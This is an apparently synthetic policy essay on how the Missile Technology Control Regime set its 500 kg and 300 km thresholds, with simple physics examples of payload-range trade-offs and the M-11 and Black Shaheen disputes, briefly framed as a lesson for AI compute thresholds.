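# The range and payload thresholds of the Missile Technology Control Regime: how they eroded, and what they suggest for AI thresholds

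## The regime and its two numbers

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal arrangement under which 35 governments coordinate export controls on missiles, unmanned aircraft and the technology for making them. Canada, France, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany founded it in April 1987 to slow the spread of vehicles that could deliver nuclear weapons. The members publish common Guidelines and a common list of controlled goods, the Annex, and each government applies both through its own export law. The strictest part of the list covers rockets and unmanned aircraft that can deliver a payload of at least 500 kilograms to a range of at least 300 kilometres, and members presume they will refuse to export these.

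### The missiles that worried Washington

The United States had not always treated missiles as a special kind of weapon. In the 1950s and 1960s it helped India, Brazil and Pakistan with space rockets and sounding rockets (research rockets that carry instruments up and fall back). After the 1973 Middle East war, Henry Kissinger was willing to give Israel intermediate-range Pershing missiles in return for a peace treaty with Egypt, though Israel eventually received the less capable Lance. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a brief by Tom Karako for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes both episodes. Karako wants the regime loosened, at least for American allies.

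By the end of the 1970s the Soviet Union was selling Scud-B ballistic missiles, with a range of 280 km, to Arab client states. Several other countries were building their own rockets, and Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, judges that this alarmed Washington more than the Soviet sales did. Bowen names Israel, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and India, all of which had civilian nuclear programmes and were suspected of having military ones. Ozga (1994), in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, records four incidents in quick succession: South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978, Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979, India launched its SLV-3 space rocket in July 1980, and the German company OTRAG tested a rocket in Libya in 1981.

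None of these countries could do the work alone. They bought components, know-how and manufacturing technology from a small number of mostly industrial states, and much of what they bought had civilian uses. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a US government body, warned in its 1980 annual report that a buyer could collect American missile technology piece by piece through ordinary commercial licences. Because the programmes depended on a few suppliers, the suppliers could slow them down by agreeing not to sell.

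President Reagan took up the idea on 30 November 1982 in National Security Decision Directive 70, the White House's *Nuclear Capable Missile Technology Transfer Policy* (1982). He ordered US agencies to block exports that would contribute to a foreign strategic missile programme, and to seek the cooperation of other supplier nations. From the start, the president could exempt allies case by case, and Reagan singled out the United Kingdom as a state that should have an exemption.

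The directive sets no numerical thresholds. It covers any unmanned vehicle that already has the equipment to deliver a nuclear warhead, and any that someone could reasonably modify to carry one "a significant distance, i.e., beyond an immediate tactical area". An official reviewing a licence application would have had to decide which modifications were reasonable and which distances were significant. This is workable for one government, whose agencies can argue out each case among themselves, but it would be much harder for seven governments whose companies compete for the same contracts.

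### Four years of talks

Formal talks began in 1983 among the United States, France, West Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, and Canada and Japan joined later, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). In a blog post, *MTCR* (2018), a former State Department official recalls that Richard Perle, who led on export controls at the Pentagon, wanted a restrictive treaty like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which five states keep their nuclear weapons and the rest promise not to acquire any. According to the post, the other G7 governments refused because developing countries already resented the NPT as discriminatory and a missile treaty would have offended them again. The Europeans also wanted no extra bureaucracy when they shipped rocket parts for the European Space Agency between countries and then to a launch site in South America. The post is a recollection from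 more than thirty years later and gets at least one date wrong (it places the agreement after Reagan left office), but the objections it describes fit the arrangement that emerged.

Richard Speier, who joined the Pentagon in 1982 to start its non-proliferation office and helped negotiate the regime, gives a different reason for doing without a treaty. In *A Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for Missiles?*, he argues that missiles differ from nuclear or chemical weapons because governments do not want to stop trade in all of them. Anti-tank and air-defence missiles, for example, often stabilise a situation. A rule that separates good missiles from bad ones must also cover engines, components and materials, where the distinction is subtle. Treaties handle such distinctions badly because their parties insist that anything the text does not prohibit is allowed. Case-by-case rulings under a treaty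 would have required a powerful adjudicating body, probably with intrusive inspections, and inspections close enough to be useful might have exposed missile secrets. Speier writes that the negotiators considered enforcement and verification and rejected both. They also did not want to repeat the experience of the Coordinating Committee (COCOM), the highly bureaucratic system through which Western states reviewed exports to the Soviet bloc.

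Both explanations can be true. Speier was arguing against later proposals for a global missile treaty, so he had a reason to present the lack of one as a design choice. In the State Department version, a regime without a treaty looks more like the most that Washington could get.

Washington needed some 18 months, by Bowen's account, to persuade all its partners that they could not control ballistic missiles without also controlling satellite launchers. The partners disliked the idea because it would extend their export controls from munitions to civilian goods, sour relations with developing countries and hinder legitimate joint space ventures. But the hardware, technology and factories for the two kinds of rocket are interchangeable, so a country that could buy the launcher would not need to buy the missile. All seven governments eventually "yielded to the laws of physics", as Speier put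 it, and agreed to control launchers too.

The seven reached an interim agreement in 1985 and announced the regime on 16 April 1987. Ozga notes that France, Italy and West Germany did not publicise their participation. The new restrictions closely matched those that the United States already applied, so Washington gained six other suppliers working to the same rules.

### What the members agreed to

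The U.S. Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1987), a fact sheet for the announcement, summarizes the Annex's two categories. Category I covers complete rockets (ballistic missiles, space launchers, sounding rockets) and complete unmanned aircraft (cruise missiles, target drones, reconnaissance drones) that can deliver at least 500 kg to at least 300 km, and the facilities for producing them. It also covers these vehicles' major subsystems, including rocket stages, re-entry vehicles, engines, guidance sets and the mechanisms that arm and fire a warhead. Category II is a longer list of lesser goods, from propellants and structural composites to flight instruments, test equipment and software, most of which have ordinary industrial uses.

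Governments weigh Category II exports case by case, considering the buyer's missile and space programmes, the likely end use and how much the item would add to a delivery system. Category I exports face "a strong presumption to deny", which a government may set aside only on rare occasions and on two conditions. First, the buyer's government must give binding undertakings that it will use the item only for the stated purpose and will not modify or copy it, or pass on the item or anything derived from it, without consent. Second, the exporting government must itself take responsibility for ensuring that the item goes only to its stated use.

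Until further notice, members authorise no exports of Category I production facilities, even on rare occasions. As Speier (1997) told US senators in *Prepared Statement by Richard Speier Before the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee Hearing*, it makes no sense for a non-proliferation regime to create new suppliers of the most sensitive items. Any system that contains a Category I item also counts as Category I, unless a buyer could not separate, remove or duplicate that item. This stops sellers from hiding a sensitive part inside a harmless product.

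The MTCR's current Guidelines apply the presumption of denial to Category I transfers "regardless of their purpose". The 1987 text does not include those words, although the settlement on space launchers already implied them. In 1993 the members also extended the regime's stated aim to cover chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones.

The regime does not cover manned aircraft, although a fighter-bomber can deliver a nuclear weapon at least as well as a Scud can. At the 1987 press conference, which Bowen describes, a Reagan administration official gave two reasons for leaving them out. Missiles offered far greater speed and surprise, and there was "no feasible way" to impose comparable controls on the aircraft market, which had existed for decades and was worth tens of billions of dollars a year. The first reason applies much better to ballistic missiles than to target drones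 and most cruise missiles, which the regime covers even though they fly no faster than a jet, so the second reason seems to have decided the matter.

These rules are not binding in international law. The MTCR rests on "political commitments", in the words of Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state (*The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, 2020). It has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to check what states declare about their nuclear activities. Bowen thinks an arrangement that governments negotiated secretly and voluntarily could not realistically have had such a body. Under the Guidelines, each decision to export "remains the sole and sovereign judgement" of the government that makes it.

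Softer arrangements hold the members to a common line. They meet at least once a year, share intelligence about missile programmes, and decide by consensus on new members and on changes to the Annex. Under a "no undercut" policy, when one member has refused an export, the others agree to refuse it as well, so that no company profits from a rival's restraint. But if a government chooses to read the rules loosely, its partners can do little beyond complaining.

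### Where 500 and 300 came from

*The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Speier 1995), an insider's history of the negotiations, gives the fullest account of the numbers. Vann Van Diepen, who later led US government work on the regime from the State Department, cautions in a foreword that the study reflects Speier's particular perspective, "including a dislike of the State Department". That dislike had little room to distort the account of the numbers, because they originated in the Pentagon.

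In a passage that CSIS reprints, Speier describes a meeting of a Defense Department working group on 3 June 1983. The group tentatively defined a nuclear-capable missile by a payload of 500 kg, a range of 300 km and an accuracy of 10 km.

The payload figure goes back to one staff member of Z Division, the non-proliferation group at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The staff member estimated that the lightest nuclear payload the countries of concern were likely to develop in the medium term would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. The working group chose 500 kg. Karako calls this conservative, and mostly it was, since a first bomb might well have weighed twice as much. But by the same estimate, a country might develop a warhead of only 450 kg, which a missile just under the payload threshold could carry.

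To set the range threshold, the group looked at Korea, the most compact theatre to which it expected nuclear-capable missiles to spread. A military planner there would want to keep launchers well back from the demilitarised zone and still hit targets well beyond it. The shortest range likely to interest such a planner appeared to be about 300 km.

The accuracy figure was a circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the target within which half the missiles fired at it will land. A 20-kiloton weapon aimed at a spread-out city damages so wide an area that small misses hardly matter. The group estimated that the error starts to reduce the damage significantly at roughly 10 km. The definition that the seven governments published in 1987 does not include this third test, only payload and range.

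Other accounts tie the 300 km figure to different regions. Bowen links it mainly to the Middle East, and a Canadian government release cited by Ozga says it matches distances in most theatres where a nuclear missile might be used. The Korean origin is better attested, because only Speier gives a date, a meeting and a line of reasoning, but negotiators from other countries may well have had Middle Eastern distances in mind when they accepted the figure. The Canadian release also gives a reason absent from Speier's passage, which is that officials thought 300 km a "convenient, workable, and achievable" parameter on which to build international controls. The number was therefore partly an estimate about war in Korea and partly something governments could agree on.

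The 300 km threshold was also very close to the range of the Scud-B, the missile that mattered most at the time. Bowen puts that range at 280 km, 20 km short. Speier nevertheless told the senators that Category I includes Scuds, and Karako describes the Scud as the only widely spread complete missile above the line in 1987. The Scud-B counts because the threshold concerns how far a missile could fly with 500 kg aboard. Its standard warhead weighs nearly twice that, and the missile flies farther with a lighter one.

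### What the numbers stand in for

The regime's founders feared nuclear-armed missiles. They set thresholds for payload (500 kg) and range (300 km) as a proxy, because officials can measure these quantities, while the threat itself is harder to observe. Douglas Hogg, a British minister, gave nearly the same explanation when a member of parliament asked about lowering the criteria. He replied that they existed to combat the spread of delivery systems for nuclear weapons, and that the government would have to look carefully at any proposal to change them (Hansard, 1991). Laws that place duties on an AI developer once a model's training has used a certain amount of computation also rely on a proxy.

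Reagan's 1982 directive targeted the danger directly instead of setting numerical thresholds, and applying it always required judgement. With two numbers, a manufacturer can tell at the design stage whether a product will face the presumption of denial. Governments can also check on each other more easily, which mattered to exporters who feared losing sales to less scrupulous rivals. The White House's *Statement by the Assistant to the President for Press Relations* (1987) presented the common guidelines and common list as a way to prevent "commercial advantage or disadvantage" among the seven.

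A numerical threshold also makes refusal easier. Speier writes in the essay on treaties that preventing proliferation "requires a willingness to offend", which governments often lack. Under a rule about intentions, an official who refuses a friendly country's request for a space launcher has to at least imply that the country might be lying about its plans. Under the MTCR, the official can cite the launcher's specifications instead, which may still annoy the buyer but doesn't accuse it of anything.

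The 500 kg and 300 km line is an imperfect proxy for danger. It has been both over-inclusive, catching harmless cases, and under-inclusive, missing harmful ones. Large drones are the standard example of over-inclusion. In New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports Under the MTCR*, a set of remarks on unmanned aerial systems, Ford says that many such aircraft now technically meet the Category I definition without posing the kind of nuclear threat it was meant to address. Space launchers are a less clear case. A country that wants only to orbit satellites is harmless today, but the rocket it buys would serve equally well as a missile tomorrow, and the founders knowingly chose to treat space launchers and missiles alike.

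The regime was under-inclusive from the start, because it exempted manned aircraft and a 450 kg warhead would fall below its payload threshold. *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018) explains that members later added controls below the thresholds because chemical and biological payloads can weigh much less than a crude nuclear bomb. Changing the numbers would not have solved the problem, since a lower payload threshold would have caught more of the light warheads but also more of the conventional weapons that the founders wanted to leave uncontrolled.

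Proxies also become outdated. The Livermore estimate was one specialist's view in 1983 of what a particular group of countries could build in the medium term. It did not cover what they might build in 2003 or 2023, and the founders set no date for reviewing it. Members have revised the Annex many times since, but 500 kg and 300 km still define its first category.

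## Trading payload for range in ballistic missiles

The MTCR's Category I threshold pairs a payload with a range, but a ballistic missile's range depends on the weight of its payload. The missile burns its propellant in the first minute or two of flight and then coasts to the target along an arc. How far it coasts depends mostly on its speed when the engine stops, and the same engine pushes a light warhead to a higher speed than a heavy one. An advertised range of 280 km therefore applies only to a warhead of a particular weight.

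A missile's range can vary widely with its payload. In *A Ballistic Missile Primer*, Fetter (1990) calculates that China's DF-3, a large missile, could carry 10 tonnes about 1,000 km, 2 tonnes about 2,800 km, or half a tonne about 3,800 km. The DF-3's specifications became public because China was selling launches on a space rocket with the same booster.

### Speed, mass and distance

The rocket equation gives the speed that a rocket gains, leaving aside gravity and air resistance:

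speed gained = exhaust speed × ln (launch mass ÷ burnout mass)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The launch mass is the missile's total mass at liftoff, and the burnout mass is what remains after the propellant has burned. Both include the payload, but it makes up a much larger share of the burnout mass. A lighter warhead therefore raises the ratio of launch mass to burnout mass, and the speed rises with the logarithm of that ratio.

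For ranges below about 500 km, over which the Earth's curvature hardly matters, a missile fired at the best angle travels roughly

range = speed² ÷ g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Because the speed is squared, a missile that flies 10 per cent faster goes about 21 per cent farther. If two versions of a missile differ only in their payload, the exhaust speed and g are the same for both and cancel out:

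new range ÷ old range = (ln of new mass ratio ÷ ln of old mass ratio)²

China's M-11, which the Chinese army calls the DF-11, is a good example. The United States and China argued over it for most of the 1990s. CSIS's *DF-11* puts its launch weight at roughly 3,800 kg, and Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, reports a range of 280 km with an 800 kg payload. If the propellant weighs 2,300 kg, an assumed figure, and the launch weight includes the 800 kg warhead, about 700 kg is left for the motor casing, guidance and structure.

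| Payload | Launch mass | Burnout mass | Mass ratio | ln of ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 kg | 3,800 kg | 1,500 kg | 2.53 | 0.930 | 280 km (reported) |
| 720 kg | 3,720 kg | 1,420 kg | 2.62 | 0.963 | about 300 km |
| 500 kg | 3,500 kg | 1,200 kg | 2.92 | 1.070 | about 370 km |

Cutting the M-11's payload to 500 kg raises its speed by about 15 per cent and its range by about a third. The missile as built was therefore well over the MTCR threshold, although it was advertised as being under it. Removing only about 80 kg of payload is enough to extend its range to 300 km.

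The result depends little on the assumed propellant mass. The range at a 500 kg payload is about 360 km with 2,000 kg of propellant and about 390 km with 2,600 kg. A real missile loses some speed to gravity and air resistance, which Fetter treats as a deduction that changes little with payload. A fixed deduction takes a larger share of speed from the slower missile, the one with the heavier warhead, so the true gain from a lighter warhead should be bigger than the formula gives.

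Figures for the Scud-B support this. Wright and Kadyshev (1994), in *An Analysis of the North Korean Nodong Missile*, model a Scud-B that flies 300 km with a warhead of about a tonne, and find that shedding a little over 150 kg would let it fly 40 km farther. Given the same masses, the simple formula predicts a gain of only about 26 km for 150 kg. The 370 km figure for the M-11 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

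### The M-11 and Pakistan

In 1984 China began developing the M-11, a solid-fuel competitor to the Scud-B, for export. In April 1991 the American press reported that China was selling it to Pakistan, where US intelligence had seen vehicles for launching it. Washington considered Pakistan a dangerous customer. Pakistan had not joined the NPT, and President George H. W. Bush had suspended aid in October 1990 because he could no longer certify that it had no nuclear explosive device.

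The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1996 background report, describes the dispute. In June 1991 the Bush administration imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies for supplying M-11 technology, and blocked export licences for missile technology, high-speed computers, and satellites that China was going to launch.

According to Wolfsthal, China held that the M-11, with a range of 280 km, fell below the 300 km limit. American officials replied that the missile would fly more than 300 km if its owner cut the payload to 500 kg. *China's Missile Sales to Islamabad Worry Washington*, an article in the arms proliferation newsletter The Risk Report, mentions a sales brochure that reportedly offered an 800 kg warhead and a range just under 300 km. The article also suggests that China had a legal argument, because Beijing had promised to follow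 the regime's original 1987 rules and the members added the clause on trading range for payload only in 1993.

This argument seems weak, because the 1987 definition already concerned what a missile could deliver, whatever warhead it came with, and China knew how the United States interpreted it. In November 1991 Secretary of State James Baker announced in Beijing that China intended to observe the MTCR's guidelines and parameters, and that the United States understood this to include the M-11. But no Chinese official joined Baker at the press conference, and a foreign ministry spokesman said only that China "may consider observing" the rules. The United States asked for a firmer commitment, and Foreign Minister Qian Qichen sent a written assurance in February 1992. The United States waived the sanctions in March, though China's public statements never mentioned the M-11.

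In September 1992, Bush agreed to sell F-16 fighters to Taiwan, which infuriated Beijing. By December, American newspapers were reporting that intelligence analysts had spotted perhaps two dozen M-11s in Pakistan. Some US officials argued that China might have kept within the guidelines if it had modified the missiles, and the administration spent months debating what to do.

In August 1993 the Clinton administration determined that China had shipped M-11 equipment but not complete missiles. It imposed two-year Category II sanctions, which barred 11 Chinese entities and Pakistan's Ministry of Defence from US government contracts and from licences for missile-related goods. A finding that China had shipped complete missiles would have triggered the harsher Category I penalties. American satellite makers, who wanted to use Chinese rockets, lobbied against even the milder sanctions, and within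 days the administration was offering to negotiate a waiver.

### The 1994 joint statement

On 4 October 1994 Secretary of State Warren Christopher and Qian signed a joint statement. The United States agreed to lift the 1993 sanctions, and China agreed that once they were lifted it would not export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying at least 500 kg at least 300 km.

The State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994), a fact sheet from the same day, explains the phrase. The ban applies to a missile that could generate enough energy to deliver 500 kg to 300 km, "regardless of its demonstrated or advertized combination of range and payload". To apply this test, an official calculates how far the missile would fly with a 500 kg payload. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the ban by fitting a heavy warhead or testing the missile only over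 short distances. China's flat ban was also stricter than the rule for the MTCR's own members, which have only a strong presumption to deny such exports.

Wolfsthal doubted that China would treat the M-11 as covered, pointing out that no Chinese official had said it exceeded the limit. Some American officials privately shared this doubt. The Congressional Research Service considered that the agreement on inherent capability made it official policy in both countries that the missile was covered. The service was right that the M-11 exceeded the limit, because no plausible set of masses keeps its range under 300 km with a 500 kg payload, but this did not guarantee that China would act accordingly. China's promise also covered only missiles, although the United States had imposed both rounds of sanctions over missile technology.

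After the United States waived the sanctions on 1 November 1994, the two governments argued less about what an M-11 could do and more about what China had delivered. By mid-1995 most US intelligence agencies reportedly believed that more than 30 M-11s were in crates at Pakistan's Sargodha air base, but they had photographs only of the crates. A senior official complained to the Risk Report that the State Department wanted to see a picture of a Chinese rocket marked "M-11". China and Pakistan both denied any transfer of M-11s.

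*China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2002) reports that Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, told senators in June 1998 that China had delivered 34 M-11s in November 1992, almost two years before the joint statement. The CIA publicly confirmed in September 1999 that Pakistan had the missiles. The State Department responded that it needed a "high standard of evidence" and had not yet decided that Category I sanctions were warranted. The report also cites US intelligence that China had meanwhile been supplying blueprints and equipment for a missile factory in Pakistan, which the 1994 promise did not clearly forbid.

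In November 2000 China announced that it had no intention of helping any country, "in any way", to develop missiles capable of carrying 500 kg to 300 km. The new pledge closed the gap over technology, at least on paper, but omitted the word "inherently". Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000) reprints the announcement and the American response. The United States had finally determined that Chinese entities had sent Category I items to Pakistan. It waived the resulting sanctions on the Chinese side in return for the pledge, but imposed them on the Pakistani recipients. In September 2001 it sanctioned another Chinese company for supplying missile technology to Pakistan.

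The concept of inherent capability settled how to classify the M-11. It had much less effect on the supply of missiles to Pakistan, partly because the missiles had probably arrived before China accepted the concept and because Washington was reluctant to impose the penalties that its own intelligence seemed to require.

### How far reconfiguration may go

The energy test comes from an American fact sheet, and the MTCR's common rules contain nothing as definite. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) requires a government reviewing an export to "take account of the ability to trade off" range and payload, but it gives no formula for doing so and no list of the changes by a buyer that officials should consider.

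The regime defines a ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance its design allows, with full tanks and on the best trajectory, regardless of any operational limits the user accepts. Payload includes the warhead and any supports that could be removed without harming the vehicle's structure. Equipment can be "capable of" a task even if it hasn't been configured for it. These definitions favour the American view of the M-11, but they describe the existing missile with a different load. They leave open whether an official should also assume a stronger airframe or longer fuel tanks.

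Even a change of warhead takes some engineering. Fetter warns that a much lighter payload shifts the missile's centre of mass, which affects its stability, and makes the missile accelerate harder and heat up more on re-entry. A guide hosted by the Federation of American Scientists lists possible remedies, including a stronger airframe, different guidance settings and heat protection for the nose. A missile might have enough energy to carry 500 kg to 300 km but break up on the way. It still meets the threshold under the State Department's test, because its motor is powerful enough and the remaining work is left to the buyer. A seller who reads "capable of delivering" literally could argue that the missile does not meet the threshold until somebody has done that work.

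Changes to the propulsion can extend range further. North Korea started with a copy of the Scud-B. Wright and Kadyshev estimate that it then made the engine about 4 per cent more efficient, which added some 40 km with the same body and payload. Next it lengthened the body to hold 25 per cent more propellant, and that version could carry 700 kg about 500 km. For the Nodong missile, it probably put four Scud engines in a wider body, enough to carry a tonne 1,000 km. China similarly lengthened the M-11. The CSIS page lists a later version, the DF-11A, that is a metre longer and 400 kg heavier and has a reported range of 500 to 600 km with a 500 kg payload.

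Christopher's account of inherent capability seems to cover some of these cases. *US, China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports* (Scherr, 1994) reports that he said the regime controls any missile that a buyer could adapt to meet the threshold "through modification". If there is no limit on the modification, this covers almost any sizeable rocket, including many that the founders did not mean to control.

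The energy test allows for a different warhead and whatever adjustments that warhead requires, but it holds the motor and the quantity of propellant fixed. A Scud with longer tanks has more energy than the original and so counts as a new missile. This seems the better place to draw the line, because an M-11 already has all the energy it needs to exceed the threshold, whereas the buyer of a shorter-range missile would have to build something to add energy. The drawback is that a country with good engineers can buy a missile below the threshold and lengthen it. Governments have to rely on their controls over components and production equipment to prevent that.

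A manufacturer can also make a missile less capable, as some American officials thought China might have done in 1992. Fitting a heavier warhead would not be enough, because the buyer could replace it, so the manufacturer would have to reduce the missile's energy. In the simple model, an M-11 carrying 500 kg stays within 300 km only if the manufacturer leaves out about 360 kg of the assumed 2,300 kg of propellant. The buyer of a liquid-fuelled missile could top up the tanks, and the annex's full-tank rule covers this case. But an M-11 has a solid motor, to which a buyer could not easily add propellant, so a version with less propellant would have been a weaker missile.

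### Who has the data

To apply the test, an official needs the missile's masses and either its exhaust speed or one reliable pairing of range and payload. The manufacturer has these figures, and its government can require them before granting a licence. The test is therefore fairly practical for exports by MTCR members, provided the exporting government wants an accurate answer.

Foreign governments and independent analysts have to estimate a missile's range and payload. Wright and Kadyshev based their model of the Nodong on press reports, knowledge of Scud technology and rough dimensions that almost certainly came from remote imaging. They call their values "necessarily approximate". Published figures for the M-11 still conflict. The CSIS page gives it a maximum range of 300 km with a 500 kg payload, which would put it exactly at the regime's threshold. That is hard to reconcile with Wolfsthal's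 figure of 280 km with 800 kg, because it would mean that cutting the payload by 300 kg added only 20 km of range.

These uncertainties hardly matter for classifying the M-11, because it falls in Category I either way. They would matter much more for a missile closer to the threshold, and manufacturers have since sold several with advertised ranges of 280 to 290 km. If a missile with the same structure and propellant as the M-11 in the example flew 280 km with 550 kg aboard, the simple formula would give it a range of about 294 km with 500 kg. An error of a few per cent in that estimate would move it across the 300 km threshold, and the MTCR has no inspectors or tribunal to settle the question. The United States later agreed a sliding scale with South Korea that set different ranges for different payloads. Such a scale specifies in advance which trade-offs a government will accept, but applying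 it still requires knowing the missile's weight.

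## Measuring the range of a cruise missile

A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range follows from its masses and its exhaust speed. A cruise missile is a small pilotless aircraft that runs its engine all the way to the target, and its range also depends on how it is flown. The MTCR applied the same range and payload thresholds to both, but for its first fifteen years it neither defined those terms nor specified how to calculate them, according to the Arms Control Association's *MTCR Closes Some Loopholes*. The members added definitions in September 2002, after a long dispute over a missile whose range France and Britain put under 300 km and the United States put over 400 km.

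### Height, speed and fuel

In level flight, a jet engine has to produce just enough thrust to balance the drag of the air. At a steady speed,

distance per kilogram of fuel = speed ÷ (drag × fuel burned per second for each unit of thrust)

If the engine is equally efficient at every height, a missile's range rises as its drag falls. Near sea level, most of the drag on a fast missile comes from pushing air aside, and this drag falls in proportion to the air's density. A much smaller part comes from the wings generating lift, and it grows as the air thins. A missile that climbs from near sea level will therefore fly farther on the same fuel.

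Suppose a missile flies 290 km just above the sea, and 5 per cent of its drag there comes from generating lift. Both figures are assumptions for the sake of illustration. With standard values for the density of the air, the formula gives these ranges:

| Cruising height | Air density (sea level = 1) | Drag (sea level = 1) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 1.00 | 1.00 | 290 km |
| 400 m | 0.96 | 0.97 | about 300 km |
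| 2 km | 0.82 | 0.84 | about 345 km |
| 4 km | 0.67 | 0.71 | about 410 km |

Flying only 400 metres higher raises this missile's range to the MTCR threshold. If producing lift causes between 2 and 10 per cent of the drag at sea level, the range at an altitude of 4 km is about 385 to 425 km. The calculation leaves out the fuel needed to climb, but a missile released from an aircraft at that height does not need to climb.

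Cruise missiles fly low because they are harder for radar to detect there, so a manufacturer who quotes the range at low altitude is describing a realistic mission. But Gormley (2002), in *The Neglected Dimension*, explains that a missile can also cover the first part of its route at a higher, more efficient altitude and descend close to the terrain only when air defences might detect it.

The other difficulty is that cruise missiles are modular. France's Apache family, which Matra began developing in 1989, was to have three versions with the same turbojet engine. Gormley and McMahon, two American analysts who studied it in the mid-1990s, attribute the differences in range to the amount of fuel in each version. The shortest-range version, a weapon for cratering runways, carried 520 kg of small bombs 140 km. If a missile burns 200 kg of fuel to fly 300 km, replacing 100 kg of its warhead with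 fuel would extend its range to about 450 km, if the fuel fits. Kerosene is much less dense than a warhead, so space may limit the exchange more than weight does.

French industry officials argued that the runway version fell below the MTCR threshold because its range was 140 km. Gormley and McMahon thought it might well reach 300 km with its full load if an aircraft released it high enough, which would put it in Category I. They recommended that the members clarify how to calculate range and payload for cruise missiles, since the existing wording seemed to be written for ground-launched ballistic missiles. The members did not do so before the first big sale.

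### The Black Shaheen

In the 1990s the United Arab Emirates (UAE) wanted a missile that its aircraft could launch from a safe distance, and Matra offered a version of the Apache called the Black Shaheen. Before the sale, Douglas Barrie reported in Flight International that some MTCR governments feared the missile's modular design would let it exceed 500 kg and 300 km. The UK Ministry of Defence had already rejected the first design from GEC-Marconi, a British competitor for the same contract, because the missile's range would be too easy to increase, but it approved a revised design.

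The main account of what followed is *Storm Shadow, Saudi & the MTCR* (2011), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk by the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis. France announced the sale of the Black Shaheen to the UAE in 1998. By then France and Britain were jointly developing a longer-range successor to the Apache, called Storm Shadow in Britain and SCALP-EG in France. The Black Shaheen was an export version of this missile. The trade press usually describes the sale as French, but Lewis believes both governments had to agree to it.

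The United States objected that the missile belonged in Category I, but France and Britain disagreed. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* (2020), France and Britain had calculated its range at sea level, whereas the United States had calculated it at altitude. Members had no agreed text establishing which method was right. Bolkcom and Squassoni noted in *Cruise Missile Proliferation* (July 2002), a briefing for Congress, that members had been debating the transfer for four years. France and Britain went ahead with it despite the American objections.

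Published figures for the missile and its parent differ widely. CSIS's *SCALP EG / Storm Shadow / SCALP Naval / Black Shaheen / APACHE AP* even gives inconsistent figures on the same page.

| Missile | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Black Shaheen, at sea level | under 300 km (French and British calculation) | Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation |
| Black Shaheen, as modified for export | 290 km, though the United States suspected more than 300 km | CSIS |
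| Black Shaheen, at altitude | over 400 km (American calculation) | Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation |
| Black Shaheen, height not given | over 250 miles, or about 400 km (US Air Force intelligence) | Arms Control Wonk |
| Storm Shadow | over 300 miles, or about 500 km | Arms Control Wonk |
| Storm Shadow | 550 km in one place, 250 to 400 km in another | CSIS |

The two estimates of about 400 km are probably not independent, because both come from the US government and the Center's fact sheet links to Lewis's post. They are still plausible. By the simple drag calculation, a missile with a range of 290 km at sea level would fly about 410 km at a height of 4 km. The French, British and American figures could therefore all be correct for the same missile.

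The payload is just as uncertain. CSIS lists the Black Shaheen's payload as 500 kg in one passage and under 500 kg in another, and it gives the ordinary Storm Shadow a 400 kg warhead. If the Black Shaheen could not carry 500 kg at all, it would fall outside Category I whatever its range. Lewis mentions reports that the manufacturer also reduced the fuel load for the UAE, and treats this change as making a breach of the guidelines less flagrant.

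### What the members agreed in Warsaw

In June 2002 Vann Van Diepen of the State Department told a Senate subcommittee that the members were refining their definitions of range and payload for both ballistic and cruise missiles. He warned that consensus among 33 countries "can be a challenge" (U.S. Senate, *Cruise Missile and UAV Threats to the United States*, 2003). That summer, Gormley wrote that the members had examined the question after the Black Shaheen decision and failed to agree. He feared that other exporters would use the confusion to sell similar missiles.

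They did agree at their plenary meeting in Warsaw on 24–27 September, and the definitions are still in the annex. Range is now the greatest distance a system can travel in stable flight, measured along the ground beneath its path. Several technical notes set out how to calculate it, and each rules out a way of getting a lower figure.

The note on flight profiles settles the argument over the Black Shaheen. For cruise missiles and other unmanned aircraft, officials must assume "the most fuel-efficient flight profile", including speed and altitude. An exporter can no longer calculate the range at sea level if the missile would fly farther at a higher altitude, or assume a cruising speed that wastes fuel. Speier told the Arms Control Association that some members had been using inefficient altitudes to argue that missiles complied, and that the new wording "closed some very important loopholes".

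The full-tank rule applies to cruise missiles as well as ballistic ones, so a seller cannot reduce a missile's range under the rule by half-filling the tank. Fitting a smaller tank can reduce it, because that changes the design. The reports of a reduced fuel load in the Black Shaheen do not specify whether the manufacturer fitted a smaller tank or put less fuel in the existing one. If it left the tank unchanged, the reduction would not count under the 2002 rule.

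Range is measured one way. This matters little for cruise missiles, which don't return, but it stops the seller of a reusable drone from calculating its range as if half the fuel were reserved for the return trip.

Range is also measured without regard to operational restrictions or to limits from telemetry, data links or other external constraints. A buyer's promise never to fly a missile beyond 250 km therefore does not reduce its range, and a drone that can fly 1,000 km still has that range if its operator's radio reaches only 200 km. The buyer could break the promise, or install a relay or an autopilot. It is less clear how to treat a limit written into the missile's own software, because the rule disregards external constraints and a manufacturer might argue that software is part of the design. A capable buyer could rewrite the software, so ignoring such a limit would seem to fit the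 rule's purpose, but the wording does not clearly require it.

Finally, the calculation assumes a standard atmosphere and no wind, so neither an exporter nor a critic can change the range by assuming a headwind or a tailwind.

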